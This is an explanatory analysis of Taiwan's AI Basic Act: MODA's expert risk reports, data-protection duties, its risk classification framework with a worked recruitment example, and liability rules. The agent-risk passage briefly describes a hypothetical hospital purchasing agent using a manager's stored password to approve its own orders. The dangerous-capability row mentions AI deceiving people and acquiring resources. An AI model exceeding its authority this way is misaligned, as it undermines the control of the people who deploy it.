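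Decisions without human review or a way to appeal ranked sixth in the human rights report, with a score of 17.16. The experts cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Danish welfare checks as examples of how algorithms can disadvantage migrant or low-income families. They added that a human decision may be a formality if officials treat an algorithm's flag as final. In the gender report, they raised a similar concern about tools that score the risk of domestic or sexual violence, because front-line workers may get used to following the score.

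The gender report also includes the example of a medical model trained mostly on male patients, which may miss the symptoms of a heart attack in women. The experts wanted suppliers to state the proportions of men and women in their training data, because a check after the hospital installs the system comes too late to fix the model.

### What the scores can show

The scores show what a small group of specialists worried about in early 2026, not how often the scenarios happen or how much harm they do. MODA calls the reports preliminary and says the scores only help rank the scenarios by concern, without showing whether any of them needs regulation. It also says it could not properly include first-hand views from the people affected, such as children and their carers, and that the experts had limited knowledge of some disadvantaged groups.

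MODA warns readers not to compare scores between reports, so a gender score of 19.52 and a children's score of 18.62 don't mean that deepfakes are a bigger threat to women than to children. The three high rankings are also not independent findings, because they all come from the same 38 questionnaires.

The tables don't show how many people rated each scenario, but it can't always have been 38. Whole-number ratings from 38 people can't average 4.40, because a total of 167 gives 4.39 and a total of 168 gives 4.42. Respondents could mark which of the three subjects they were focusing on, and some probably skipped the others. In a group of 20, one person lowering a likelihood rating from 5 to 3 would reduce the score by about 0.4, enough to move deepfakes from third place to fourth in the human rights report.

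Some questions were also vaguer than the results suggest. The form asked about AI that generates realistic images or voices and "affects children", but MODA reports the answers under a heading about impersonation fraud and sexual blackmail, which would sound more serious. Every scenario in the questionnaire described something going wrong, so it is not surprising that all the averages were above 3, the middle of the scale.

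The reports contain several errors as well:

- The human rights text describes AI manipulation as a risk whose impact exceeds its likelihood. The table has it the other way round, with 3.67 for impact and 4.14 for likelihood.
- The same report lists unexplained decisions among the scenarios with both high likelihood and high impact, although their impact score is the second lowest of the 18.
- The shared question on intellectual property has the same two averages in the human rights and gender reports but different ones in the children's report. There, the usual pair appears beside data leaks, so MODA probably swapped the two rows.

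A sector authority can still use the scenarios as a checklist, and the written comments are more informative than the scores. In the children's questionnaires, for example, experts recommended a complaints procedure for almost every scenario, and MODA concludes that the lack of one is a gap in current governance. But the reports do not commit any ministry to filling that gap. MODA presents the experts' proposals as material for discussion and states that they are not government policy.

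### What a fuller assessment would add

A fuller human rights impact assessment would normally examine a particular system or policy and the people it affects. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, for example, public bodies and some private ones must do an assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what specific harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should also consult the people who may be affected, act on what they find, and track whether the response works.

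Assessors of a hypothetical companion chatbot for teenagers would first list the rights at stake, such as health, privacy and protection from exploitation. They would interview teenagers, parents and school counsellors, including some in rural and Indigenous communities. Then they would test how the chatbot responds to signs of self-harm in each language its users speak, and check what it stores. The company would have to fix the failures or withdraw the product, name someone to handle complaints, and repeat the tests when it changes the model. This would take longer than the roughly nine weeks MODA had, but it could establish whether the product is harming anyone.

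In the human rights report, MODA's own experts recommended that developers look for unequal effects on different groups, check whether training data are representative, and simulate risky situations before they release a system. Such work would also meet the Judicial Reform Foundation's demand, made before the Act passed, that the public take part in AI policy. The National Human Rights Commission had a chance to comment on 9 February, but MODA merged the participants' views and did not attribute any to the commission.

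The standing mechanism would be the obvious place for fuller assessments, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs describes it as under deliberation and gives no start date. In March, the ministry's gender equality group told officials to review the effects of AI on gender regularly. The minutes of the group's next meeting, on 18 August (數位發展部, 2026), show no agenda item on the assessment, although the group did ask departments to build gender perspectives into their AI plans.

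The cabinet has created its own human rights impact assessment, which covers older people and children. Two legislators, Fan Yun (範雲) and Wu Li-hua (伍麗華), objected that it could not assess effects on young people or between generations. They asked for a way to assess these within nine months, according to 行政院's *立法院第 11屆第 4會期第 15次會議制定「青年基本法」通過之附帶決議一覽表* (2026), the cabinet's list of resolutions on the Youth Basic Act. AI policy could also go through this wider procedure, but MODA's human rights report refers AI questions only to existing human rights groups in the cabinet and ministries.

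### Article 14: less data, and protection from the start

Privacy came up in all three reports, and it is one of the few subjects on which the Act gives sector authorities a fairly specific task. Article 14 requires them to consult the data protection authority, avoid unnecessary collection, processing or use of personal data when people develop or apply AI, and promote measures that build data protection into a system's design and default settings.

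In the official text from the Presidential Office (總統府), the word 應 ("shall") appears only before the second part, on design and defaults. But that part begins 並應 ("and shall also"), so the natural reading is that both parts are duties.

Protection by design means developers deal with privacy while they build a system, for instance by processing a voice recording on the user's phone so that it never reaches a server. Protection by default means the most private setting applies unless the user changes it. The experts on children went further and proposed that AI services collect no data about children by default.

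An education ministry could apply Article 14 to a learning app that picks exercises for each pupil. The app needs a record of which questions the pupil got wrong, but not the pupil's location or contacts, so the ministry could refuse to approve a version that collects them. Login times are a harder case because they may help a teacher notice that a pupil has stopped working, but a weekly total would do this as well as a minute-by-minute record. The ministry could also require the supplier to delete the records after the school year and to get the family's agreement before using them to train other products.

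Data minimisation can conflict with fairness. A supplier that holds no data on pupils' sex or Indigenous status has little to leak, but it can't tell whether its model underrates girls or Indigenous pupils. Suppliers would also need data on sex to state the proportions of men and women in their training data, as the experts proposed. One solution is to collect sensitive details from a small group of volunteers, store them separately and use them only for testing. The word "unnecessary" in Article 14 leaves room for this, since testing for discrimination is a legitimate need.

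Foreign platforms are a bigger obstacle. According to the human rights report, experts found it difficult to enforce Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act against them. Some of these platforms make users agree to share their data with third parties before they can use the service. Article 14 does not solve this, because it gives sector authorities no new powers over companies.

### The judgment on health insurance data

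Article 14 does not define "unnecessary", but Article 4 points to a standard. It allows the government to promote the reuse of non-sensitive data only if doing so respects the constitutional protection of privacy. The Constitutional Court's Judgment No. 13 of 2022 (111年憲判字第13號) is the leading decision on what that protection requires for large databases.

National Health Insurance covers nearly everyone in Taiwan, and its administration makes claims data available for research. In 2012 a group of citizens, backed by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, asked the administration to stop releasing their records for purposes other than insurance. It refused, and the administrative courts sided with it. The Constitutional Court ruled on the case on 12 August 2022.

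The court upheld a clause in the Personal Data Protection Act that lets public bodies and academic institutions use medical data for necessary research without consent, provided that the data no longer identify anyone. But it found three faults in the surrounding law. Taiwan had no independent body to supervise data protection. No statute set out clearly who could store the insurance data and pass them on, for what purposes and with what safeguards. And people had no right to opt out of uses beyond the original purpose. The court gave the state three years to correct these faults. If there was still no rule on opting out by then, people could demand an end to the further uses of their data.

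The court also treated a record as personal data if someone could trace it back to an individual, even by a difficult method. This matters for AI because developers often replace names with codes and treat the result as anonymous. For example, a hospital that wanted to train a model on coded insurance records to predict kidney failure would need a clear legal basis and a way for patients to opt out. Patients should be able to opt out before training, since it is very hard to remove one person's influence from a finished model. Article 14 would also raise the narrower question of whether the model needs each patient's full history or only the tests and prescriptions related to kidney disease.

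### The data protection authority

Under Article 14, sector authorities should consult the independent supervisor that the court called for. In 2023, parliament named a Personal Data Protection Commission as the future authority, and a preparatory office opened that December. The government missed the court's August 2025 deadline and had still not formally set up the commission when MediaLaws reported in the first half of 2026.

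A ministry can consult the preparatory office in the meantime, so the delay does not excuse ignoring Article 14. But the office is part of the executive and lacks the independence the court had in mind. The lack of independence matters most when the ministry itself wants the data. For example, a health ministry that hopes to build a medical AI industry has a reason to consider large collections of patient records necessary.

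Even an independent commission would have limited influence under this article, because ministries must consult it but don't have to follow its advice. A ministry could give the advice more influence by publishing it with the draft rules and explaining where it disagrees.

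## Classifying the risks of an AI use

The March reports from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) ranked scenarios by how much they worried experts, but sector authorities decide which uses of AI need rules. Article 16 requires them to follow a common framework from MODA in making that decision. MODA sent a draft to the cabinet in March 2026, according to its project web page, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*. The Central News Agency (中央社) reported that MODA issued version 1.0 of the AI Risk Classification Framework (人工智慧風險分類框架) on 7 July, with immediate effect.

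The framework is a procedure for officials, with a blank checklist. Tseng describes it in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* as a rulebook that government agencies must follow. It does not bind companies, but they will have to follow any rules the authorities later base on it.

### The four steps

An official works through the checklist separately for each use of AI in the sector.

1. **List the uses.** The official describes each use that companies have adopted or plan to adopt, the technology behind it and everyone it involves. This includes third parties whom the system affects but who never use it.
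2. **Identify risks.** The official compares the use with 20 types of risk and marks each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable".
3. **Assess them.** For every "yes", the official decides whether the risk could cause serious harm if no safeguards existed. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "hard to judge".
4. **Respond.** The official lists the laws and measures that already deal with the risk and rates their coverage as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent. Where coverage falls short, the authority plans something new.

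The second step could screen out a risk that should be tested in the third. "Not applicable" means that the use by its nature has no source of the risk. "No" means that there is a potential link but the risk falls below the "threshold for identification" (識別門檻), which MODA does not define. A risk marked "no" does not go on to the third step. MODA's instruction to ignore safeguards applies only to the third step, so an official could mark a risk "no" in the second because the supplier has already dealt with it, and the harm would never be tested. An authority can prevent this by ignoring safeguards in both steps.

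In the fourth step, officials choose from two groups of measures. To promote AI, they can help an industry write its own code of conduct, offer self-assessment lists or set up an advice service for small firms. To control AI, they can demand information from companies, require labels on AI-generated content, or make a system pass a review before release. They must restrict or ban a use if it causes one of the harms in Article 5 and current technology cannot adequately control the risk, but they need a basis in their own statutes to do so. Officials must also weigh what the sector would lose by not using AI.

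### The twenty risk types

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **A. Technical and design flaws** | |
| A1 Security flaws and attacks | Attackers steal data or take control of the system |
| A2 Lack of transparency or explainability | Nobody can work out how the system reached a result |
| A3 Behaviour contrary to human intentions and social values | Badly set goals lead to results the developer did not want |
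| A4 Dangerous capabilities | The system has abilities that could cause major harm |
| A5 Breaches of privacy and data protection law | Developers collect or use personal data without a proper basis, or fail to secure it |
| A6 Infringement of intellectual property | Training uses protected works without permission, or outputs copy them too closely |
| A7 Unfair discrimination or bias | Some groups get worse results because of skewed data or design |
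| A8 False or misleading information | The system produces errors that people act on |
| **B. Problems in use** | |
| B1 Over-reliance and unsafe use | People follow advice without checking it, or become emotionally dependent |
| B2 Loss of human autonomy | People hand important decisions to AI |
| B3 Illegal content | The system generates material such as child abuse images or incitement to violence |
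| B4 Fraud and misuse of deepfakes | Criminals fake a voice, face or identity |
| B5 Use in cyberattacks | People without technical training can launch attacks |
| B6 Agents acting beyond their authority | The system takes steps that nobody permitted |
| **C. Effects on society and the environment** | |
| C1 Unbalanced competition | Companies or countries rush out systems before testing them fully |
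| C2 Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | A few organisations control the technology |
| C3 Greater inequality and worse jobs | Automation removes jobs or lowers their quality |
| C4 Loss of value in human creative work | Cheap imitation takes away creators' income |
| C5 Environmental harm | Training and running models uses a lot of energy |
| C6 Cognitive warfare and information sovereignty | Organised campaigns manipulate public debate |

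Dangerous capabilities (A4) include deceiving or manipulating people, acquiring resources and developing new abilities. A developer may build them in, or the system may acquire them by itself. This type covers what a system can do, even if nobody has used it that way yet. For example, a chemistry model that can suggest how to make a nerve agent would get a "yes" even if all its current customers are drug companies. MODA's examples of serious harm include a model that helps someone obtain information about controlled dangerous substances.

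An agent (B6) is a system that plans a task, uses other software and keeps working without a person directing each step. If its goal is incomplete or its surroundings change, it may depart from its instructions or gain access to systems without permission. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent told to prevent shortages might find a manager's stored password and use it to approve its own orders. The agent is still pursuing its assigned goal and no outsider has attacked the hospital, so neither the security row nor the cyberattack row fits well. MODA also warns that several agents can trigger one another's actions too quickly for people to step in.

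Information manipulation (C6) covers the use of generated text, automated accounts and deepfakes to interfere with elections, public debate or policymaking. It overlaps with false information (A8), such as a chatbot inventing a flood warning by mistake, and with fraud (B4), such as a criminal faking a mayor's voice to demand money. Spreading false warnings on a large scale to undermine trust in the authorities falls under C6.

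B6 and C6 are also the two types that MODA added to the 18 in the questionnaire for its March human rights report (數位發展部). MODA plans to keep reviewing the list and tells authorities to watch for new risks not on it.

The third group is hard to apply to a single use. MODA's example of serious environmental harm is large-scale AI training that raises data centres' energy use enough to affect Taiwan's carbon targets. One company's model would rarely do this alone, though many together could. The checklist has no way to add up small contributions from separate uses.

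### How closely the list follows MIT's

MODA's list of types closely resembles the AI Risk Repository, though MODA does not name a source. Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first published the repository in 2024. It collects risks from the research literature and sorts them into seven domains, with about two dozen narrower categories.

Ten of MODA's 20 headings (A1, A2, A4, A8, B1, B2, C2, C3, C4 and C5) match one of these categories almost word for word. "Over-reliance and unsafe use" is one example. Another six (A3, A5, A7, B4, B5 and C1) cover much the same ground with a different scope or emphasis. This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the match was closer still in March, when A3 was about AI pursuing goals that conflict with human values.

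MODA adapted the other four more freely. It gave intellectual property its own row, although the repository has no separate category for it. It replaced toxic content with the narrower category of illegal content, which officials can identify more easily because Taiwanese law already defines much of it. The rows on agents and information manipulation overlap with parts of the repository but reflect MODA's own concerns.

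The list leaves out several of MIT's categories, including the welfare of AI systems and failures of governance. The most important omission in practice is a lack of capability or robustness, when a system does not work well enough. A model that misses tumours on scans from an older machine may not be biased, insecure or badly aligned with its developer's aims, so an official would have to put the problem under false information (A8) or over-reliance (B1). Since the Act includes robustness among its principles, MODA would have good reason to add a row for it.

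### The test for high risk

Articles 5 and 17 attach duties to "high-risk" uses, but the Presidential Office's text (總統府) of the Act contains no definition of the term. MODA takes its test from the explanatory note to Article 17, which gives the legislative reasons for the article but is not part of the statute, and from the list of harms in Article 5. Under the note, an authority looks at the potential risk and the degree of impact. MODA then directs it to classify a use as high-risk if the use could seriously harm any of these six interests:

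- national security
- people's fundamental rights
- safety of life
- property
- social order
- the environment.

Fundamental rights include personal liberty, privacy, equality and the rights in the human rights treaties that Taiwan has made part of its domestic law. MODA introduces the six interests with "for example" (例如), so an authority could perhaps rely on an interest outside the list, although the checklist has boxes only for these six.

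The authority must judge inherent risk, which is the harm a use could cause, leaving aside any laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards. Tseng and Cheng point out in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that potential harm is enough, even if nobody has suffered damage. For example, software that recommends insulin doses is high-risk because an unchecked wrong dose could kill a patient. The official must disregard the fact that a nurse checks each dose and the pump refuses extreme values.

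MODA does not define "serious", and it sets no minimum probability or number of victims. By contrast, its March reports multiplied likelihood by severity. In those reports, biased decisions ranked 14th of the 18 human rights scenarios, with a score of 14.87 out of 25. Under the July test, such a low score would not matter if serious harm is possible.

MODA gives officials a table of examples for each type of risk and the interests it may affect. For instance, an unexplained refusal of credit with no way to appeal counts as serious harm to property, and automated medical decisions that delay emergency treatment count as serious harm to life. MODA states that these examples are illustrations rather than real Taiwanese cases and that officials must still judge each use individually. According to a note on the form, officials should also consider how vulnerable disadvantaged groups are, including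 people who belong to more than one of these groups.

The whole use is high-risk if the answer to the question on serious harm is "yes" in any of the 20 rows. High-risk uses require warnings and rules on liability.

Under Article 5 of the Act, a product or system must carry a warning only if the central sector authority, after consulting MODA, has decided that it is high-risk. The framework mentions only the sector authority, and the form has no space to record a consultation. An authority should therefore consult MODA before it makes a finding and keep a record of the consultation, because a company that objects to a warning could otherwise argue that the finding was improper.

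### When harm is hard to judge

An official who cannot yet tell whether a use could cause serious harm may tick "hard to judge" (尚難判斷). This does not make the use high-risk, but the authority must set up continuous monitoring, collect data on the use and comments from the people concerned, and reconsider the answer at its next inventory. MODA aims to notice a growing risk before anyone has confirmed harm.

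The main text advises authorities to monitor (宜), but the notes on the checklist require it (應). The notes are the safer guide because they apply directly to the person filling in the form.

MODA does not set a date for the next inventory, so an authority could tick "hard to judge" to avoid a difficult decision and leave the use in that category for years. To prevent this, the authority could record what evidence would settle the question and when it expects to have it. For a new companion chatbot, this might be six months of complaints and an independent test of how the chatbot responds to users in crisis. If the supplier already knows the missing fact, such as what data the model was trained on, the official should ask for it instead of ticking the box.

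Some uses, such as deepfakes, are clearly high-risk but keep changing. For these, MODA advises authorities to collect real cases so they can adjust the rules later.

### Military uses

MODA's framework excludes AI developed or used for national defence and military purposes, and leaves it to defence law. The Act itself contains no such exception.

Coverage depends on purpose, so the framework covers a drone that surveys rice fields but not the same drone on an army patrol. National security is still one of the six protected interests because a civilian system can also threaten it, for example through a fault in a power grid's control software. MODA's examples make the boundary somewhat unclear, since they include a major "defence decision system" (防禦決策系統) whose algorithm nobody can audit. The framework would not apply to such a system unless the term means something civilian, such as defence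 against cyberattacks.

### A recruitment tool on the checklist

Suppose a company buys a tool that scores CVs. The supplier trained it on the company's past hiring decisions. A recruiter invites the highest-scoring applicants to an interview, and everyone else gets an automatic rejection. In a trial, 400 women and 600 men apply. The tool selects 40 women (10%) and 90 men (15%).

An official at the labour ministry starts with the inventory. The use is ranking job applicants, and the technology is a machine-learning model trained on past decisions. The people involved are the supplier, the employer, its recruiters and the 1,000 applicants, including the 870 who were turned down. The official then goes through all 20 rows and ticks "yes" in seven.

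| Type | Why the official ticks it | Possible serious harm without safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Security | A leak would expose 1,000 CVs | No: the CVs hold contact details and work history, but no health or bank data |
| A2 Transparency | Rejected applicants can't find out why | No on its own, but it makes bias harder to detect |
| A5 Privacy | The tool processes personal data | No: it uses only what people submitted for the job |
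| A7 Discrimination | Past decisions may have favoured men | **Yes: fundamental rights** |
| B1 Over-reliance | The recruiter may trust the scores without reading the CVs | No on its own: any unfair ranking counts under A7 |
| B2 Autonomy | Nobody reviews the rejections | No on its own, for the same reason |
| C3 Inequality and jobs | If many employers buy the tool, one low score could shut a person out of a whole industry | Hard to judge |

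Six rows (A3, A6, A8, C1, C2 and C5) get a "no" because the link is weak. For instance, the tool uses some electricity, but not enough to matter. The other seven (A4, B3 to B6, C4 and C6) are not applicable to a tool that only scores CVs. Another official might well answer a few of these rows differently, especially those on transparency and autonomy.

The answer on discrimination is the easiest to defend because MODA's table lists systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as an example of serious harm to fundamental rights. The tool is therefore high-risk, and the official could have concluded this before the trial, since the test requires only that harm be possible. The row on inequality adds a duty to monitor how many employers use the tool.

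### What the trial figures add

The figures still help the official decide how urgent the problem is. If women had been selected at the men's rate, 60 would have got interviews instead of 40. If the tool selected men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants, the same percentages would mean interviews for four women and nine men, and chance could easily explain the difference.

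Even a gap too large to be explained by chance does not prove that the tool is biased. Suppose the company was filling two kinds of job, and the tool selected 25% of applicants for the first and 5% for the second, regardless of sex. If 100 women and 300 men applied for the first job, and 300 women and 300 men for the second, the tool would have selected 40 women and 90 men in total, even though it selected both sexes at the same rate within each job. The official should therefore ask for the figures by job before drawing conclusions.

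Smaller groups are harder to check. If 20 of the women are Indigenous and the tool selects them at the same 10% rate as other women, there is a 12% chance that none gets an interview. The company would need to combine results from several rounds of hiring to get informative figures. It could also test the tool with pairs of CVs that are identical except for a detail that suggests the applicant's sex or background.

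MODA's framework gives no numerical threshold for when unequal treatment becomes "systematic" or the harm "serious". Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of unequal impact. In this case the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, so the tool would fail that test. The labour ministry could adopt a ratio for its own sector, ideally with a minimum sample size, but it should use the ratio to decide which tools to investigate first. If the ministry used it to decide which tools are high-risk, any tool that had not yet harmed anyone would pass, which is contrary to the idea of inherent risk.

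In the fourth step, the official considers existing law. The Employment Service Act already forbids employers to discriminate by sex, age, marital status or disability, among other grounds. It also forbids them to demand private information unrelated to the job, as Yam News (蕃新聞) explained in October 2026. MODA's gender report (數位發展部) notes that the Gender Equality in Employment Act still applies when an employer uses AI.

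The official would probably rate this coverage as partial. The laws prohibit the harm, but an applicant who receives one rejection can't see the pattern across 1,000 CVs. The experts in MODA's human rights report likewise said that discrimination by AI may be spread over many cases and so be hard to notice and prove. A new measure could require employers to compare interview rates by sex and keep the results. On the form, the official also estimates how far the measure would reduce the risk and whether it might hold back innovation. Such a measure could go in the guide to workplace AI that MODA and the labour ministry were planning. On 6 October, Deputy Minister of Digital Affairs Hou Yi-hsiu (侯宜秀) said the guide would appear that month and cover recruitment, but carry no penalties.

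If the official had rated existing law as sufficient, the ministry would not need to list a new measure on the form, but the tool would still be high-risk.

Safeguards are harder to identify. Suppose the supplier offers a version in which a recruiter must read each CV before seeing its score. The official must judge the objective features of the use but ignore technical means of reducing its risk, and the reading requirement could count as either. A sensible approach is to ask whether the employer can switch it off. If so, it is a safeguard and the official should ignore it. If the product can't work without it, it is part of the use, though the official must still consider whether a score might sway the recruiter.

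### Could too many uses be high-risk?

Judging an AI use by its inherent risk has advantages. A supplier can't avoid a high-risk label by promising human oversight that nobody carries out. The label also stays the same when a safeguard fails or parliament changes a law, and it shows where safeguards matter most.

The disadvantage is that a lot of useful, well-controlled software could cause serious harm without those controls. MODA's examples include interference with medical devices or automated navigation, and misleading information that costs investors large sums. Read literally, these examples could cover almost any connected device in a hospital and any chatbot that answers questions about shares. If most AI in a sector is classed as high-risk, companies and the public can no longer use the label to identify which uses deserve the most attention. People may also stop reading the warnings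 if they appear on so many products.

MODA tries to limit this by requiring that the harm be serious and that authorities choose proportionate measures in the fourth step. But authorities choose those measures after the label is assigned, and the duties in Articles 5 and 17 depend on the label. A hospital device would therefore need a warning even if it had excellent safeguards.

An authority can reduce the problem by describing uses narrowly. The whole category "AI in hospitals" would be high-risk because some of it could kill patients. If the authority lists dose recommendations and appointment reminders separately, only dose recommendations might qualify as high-risk. Publishing the coverage rating next to the label would also help, since readers could tell a dangerous use with good controls from one with poor controls.

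### Could ministries miss some or disagree?

Leaving the decision to each sector authority risks inconsistent classifications. MODA's table mentions recruitment and school admissions in the same example of discrimination, but different ministries would assess them. The labour ministry could classify a tool for ranking applicants as high-risk while the education ministry finds a nearly identical one acceptable. Both could have followed the checklist correctly, because it lets each ministry judge what counts as "serious".

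The rule that one "yes" is enough makes such differences larger. Suppose a use has seven doubtful rows, and a relaxed official answers "yes" to each 5% of the time while a cautious one does so 20% of the time. If the rows are independent, the relaxed official will label about 30% of such uses high-risk and the cautious one about 79%. Real rows are related, so the figures would differ, but a modest difference in caution can still produce very different results.

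Some uses may get no label. Each authority lists the AI in the industries it regulates, but people ask a general chatbot about their health, taxes and homework, so the health, finance and education ministries could each assume that another will assess the chatbot. An authority that also promotes its industry may be reluctant to look for high-risk uses.

The framework does little to reveal such gaps. MODA sets no deadline for completing the checklist and does not require authorities to publish the result. It refers members of the public with concerns to a passage on participation, but that passage describes cooperation between government, industry and other groups only in general terms. There is no procedure for asking a ministry to assess a use it has overlooked.

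Consultation with MODA under Article 5 could make the labels more consistent, since one body would see the proposed findings from every sector. It is less likely to catch missing labels, because a ministry that finds no high risk may see no reason to consult. MODA could address this by collecting all completed checklists, including those without a high-risk finding, and comparing how ministries treated similar tools.

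### Why MODA chose types rather than tiers

The Chinese name of the framework uses 分類 (sorting into types) rather than 分級 (ranking by level). Hou has stressed in public that this was deliberate and a key difference from the EU, according to *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照*, a post by Fngi (2026) on a technology site. The post does not give Hou's reasons. The EU AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk and regulates the higher levels more strictly, as Kuo Jung-chin (郭戎晉) explains in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*.

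The Ministry of Digital Affairs' account of the framework suggests some reasons for listing types of risk instead of setting fixed tiers. The ministry wants government ministries to have a common language for AI risks, while each sector authority keeps the final power and responsibility and turns the framework into binding rules. Fixed tiers would make many of those authorities' decisions in advance, for every sector. The framework also gives priority to supporting innovation, and a list of types does not in itself restrict anything.

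Classifying risks by type also has practical advantages. Telling a bank that its model has an explainability problem is more useful than telling it that the model is in the second-highest tier, because the bank then knows what to fix. The list of types is also easy to extend. MODA added agents between March and July without having to decide how strictly the law should treat them.

In practice, the framework still produces something like tiers. Authorities must restrict or ban some uses, attach duties to high-risk ones and monitor those that are hard to judge, and they can leave the rest alone. The main difference from the EU is who decides which tier a use belongs in, and when. A company in the EU can compare its product with a list in the legislation, although some cases remain unclear. In Taiwan, the supplier of the recruitment tool can fill in the checklist, but it won't know the official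 classification until the labour ministry has made a finding.

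## What must follow a high-risk finding

Once a sector authority finds a use of AI high-risk, Article 5 of the AI Basic Act requires the product to carry precautions or a warning. Article 17 requires the government to decide who is liable for harm and under what conditions, and to set up relief, compensation or insurance. Any further requirements depend on the kind of risk and the authority's existing powers.

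| Measure | Must or may | What the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions or warnings | Must, for a high-risk use | A finding, after consulting MODA; a statute if it wants to fine companies |
| Liability rules | Must, for a high-risk use | Usually a new or amended statute |
| Relief, compensation or insurance | Must set up at least one | A statute and a source of money |
| Information from companies | May | Powers of inspection or inquiry in its own laws |
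| Approval before release | May | A statute, because this restricts business |
| Restriction or ban | Must, if the use causes a harm listed in Article 5 | A power in existing law |

MODA's framework lets authorities combine the optional measures in any order. A review before release can include an impact assessment, an audit by a recognised outside body, technical documents and a log of what the system does. If a system affects particular groups, such as Indigenous peoples or recent immigrants, the authority can also require a way to complain.

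Article 16, which governs bans, covers any use that causes one of the harms in Article 5, even if nobody has found the use high-risk. A sales chatbot that makes false claims about a product could qualify. MODA also requires that current technology cannot adequately control the risk, a condition that is not in the Act. An authority that declines to ban a harmful use because technology can control the risk should at least make sure that the company uses that technology.

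Authorities' existing powers vary a lot between fields. The health ministry can revoke a medical device's licence or order a recall. In recruitment, city and county governments can fine an employer that discriminates, but hiring software has no licence to revoke.

### The dispute over warnings

In the text from the Presidential Office (總統府), the second paragraph of Article 5 is a single sentence with two parts. The first makes the best interests of children and young people the government's principle. The second requires clear precautions or warnings on AI products or systems that a central sector authority, in consultation with MODA, finds high-risk. The Act does not explain how the two parts relate.

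On one reading, the duty to attach warnings applies only to uses that affect minors. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary describes the duty this way under the heading of protecting minors, but it also says, without that limit, that high-risk products must carry labels. The argument for the narrow reading is that parliament put the protection of minors and the warnings in one sentence. The opening words about minors look out of place if the warnings have nothing special to do with them.

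The broad reading is more convincing. The part of the sentence about warnings does not mention minors, and legislators could easily have added them. MODA's framework tells authorities to require warnings for every high-risk use. Liao Chien-yu (廖建瑜, 2026), a presiding judge at the Taiwan High Court, also treats the duty as general in *醫療領域人工智慧之規範模式選擇*, an article on regulating medical AI. The opening words still have a purpose on this reading, because an authority can require simpler language or a notice to parents where children are likely to use a product.

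The choice matters most for products that only adults use, such as software that recommends chemotherapy doses for adult patients. An authority risks little by requiring a warning on such a product, because other laws often require one already. For example, Article 7 of the Consumer Protection Act requires conspicuous warnings on goods and services that may endanger consumers' lives, health or property.

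Authorities will also have to decide who should see the warning. Job applicants never see the packaging of the software that scores them, so the labour ministry might require a notice in the job advertisement. If a diagnostic tool misses more tumours on scans from older machines, the doctor needs to know that, while the patient needs to know that the hospital uses AI at all. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would help neither of them. Products with many uses are harder to label, because the finding concerns a use but the warning goes on the product. If only a chatbot's medical advice is high-risk, the warning should appear when someone asks about their health, rather than on every page.

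### Where the research exemption ends

The second paragraph of Article 17 exempts AI research and development before actual use. The exemption ends when developers test a system in a real environment or use their results to provide a product or service.

The research exemption covers only the special rules on liability and compensation in the first paragraph of the same article. Researchers who leak patients' records or injure a volunteer are still liable under ordinary law, and Article 14's duty to limit data collection also applies to research.

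If a hospital team is developing a program to find lung tumours, the exemption applies while the team trains the program on old scans. The exemption ends once doctors see the program's answers during a trial with patients. It also ends if the team gives the finished program to other hospitals for free, because the Act refers to providing a product, not selling one.

The exemption is harder to apply when teams run a new program in the background on each day's scans and hide its answers from the doctors, as they often do. This can't change anyone's treatment, but it is still a test in a real hospital, so on a literal reading the exemption has ended. This matters little in practice, since a hidden result is unlikely to injure anyone. It is also unclear whether researchers who publish a model for anyone to download are providing a product. The EU AI Act similarly excludes research and testing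 before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a woman has a chest scan at a private hospital. Imported software marks the scan as clear, and the radiologist checks the scan and agrees. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds advanced lung cancer, and a review shows that a small tumour was visible on the first scan.

The software is regulated under the Medical Devices Act. Article 3 covers diagnostic software, including AI, as Wu Ying-chih (吳英志, 2026) explains in *從負責任AI執行論醫療AI開發及應用*. The health ministry could also find the use high-risk without much difficulty, because MODA's examples of serious harm include a wrong AI-aided diagnosis for which responsibility is unclear. But the special liability rules do not exist yet, so the patient has to rely on older laws. She must go through mediation before she can sue.

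| Defendant | Main legal basis | What the patient must prove | What the defendant must prove to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Civil Code, Article 184; Medical Care Act, Article 82 | Harm, lack of due care beyond reasonable clinical discretion, and causation | Nothing, unless the court eases the patient's burden |
| Hospital | Civil Code, Article 188; Medical Care Act, Article 82 | The radiologist's fault or the hospital's own, and causation | For the radiologist's fault, that it chose and supervised staff with care |
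| Manufacturer or importer | Consumer Protection Act, Articles 7 to 9; Civil Code, Article 191-1 | Harm, and its link to the software | That the software met the technical and professional standards of its time |
| State | State Compensation Act, Articles 2 and 3 | An official's unlawful and negligent conduct, or a defective public facility, and causation | Nothing at first |

Under Article 82 of the Medical Care Act, courts judge a radiologist's care by local medical practice, the available facilities and the urgency of the case. If most radiologists would have missed a tumour of that size, a claim against the radiologist will probably fail. A radiologist who barely looked at the scan because the software had marked it clear was probably careless, but one who looked properly and gave too much weight to the software's result may not have been. The medical record is unlikely to show which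 happened.

Liao proposes writing into law that AI advice is only a reference and that the doctor is responsible for the final diagnosis. This would give patients a clear person to sue, but it would not help a patient whose doctor had taken proper care, since courts would still ask whether the doctor was negligent. Liao also cites research suggesting that failing to use AI could become negligent as medical standards change.

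The hospital itself may have been careless, for example by installing an update without checking it or ignoring staff complaints. The patient would need internal records to show this. A court can order the hospital to produce them, and if it refuses without good reason, the court may accept the patient's account of what they contain. But such an order does not help if the system kept no log.

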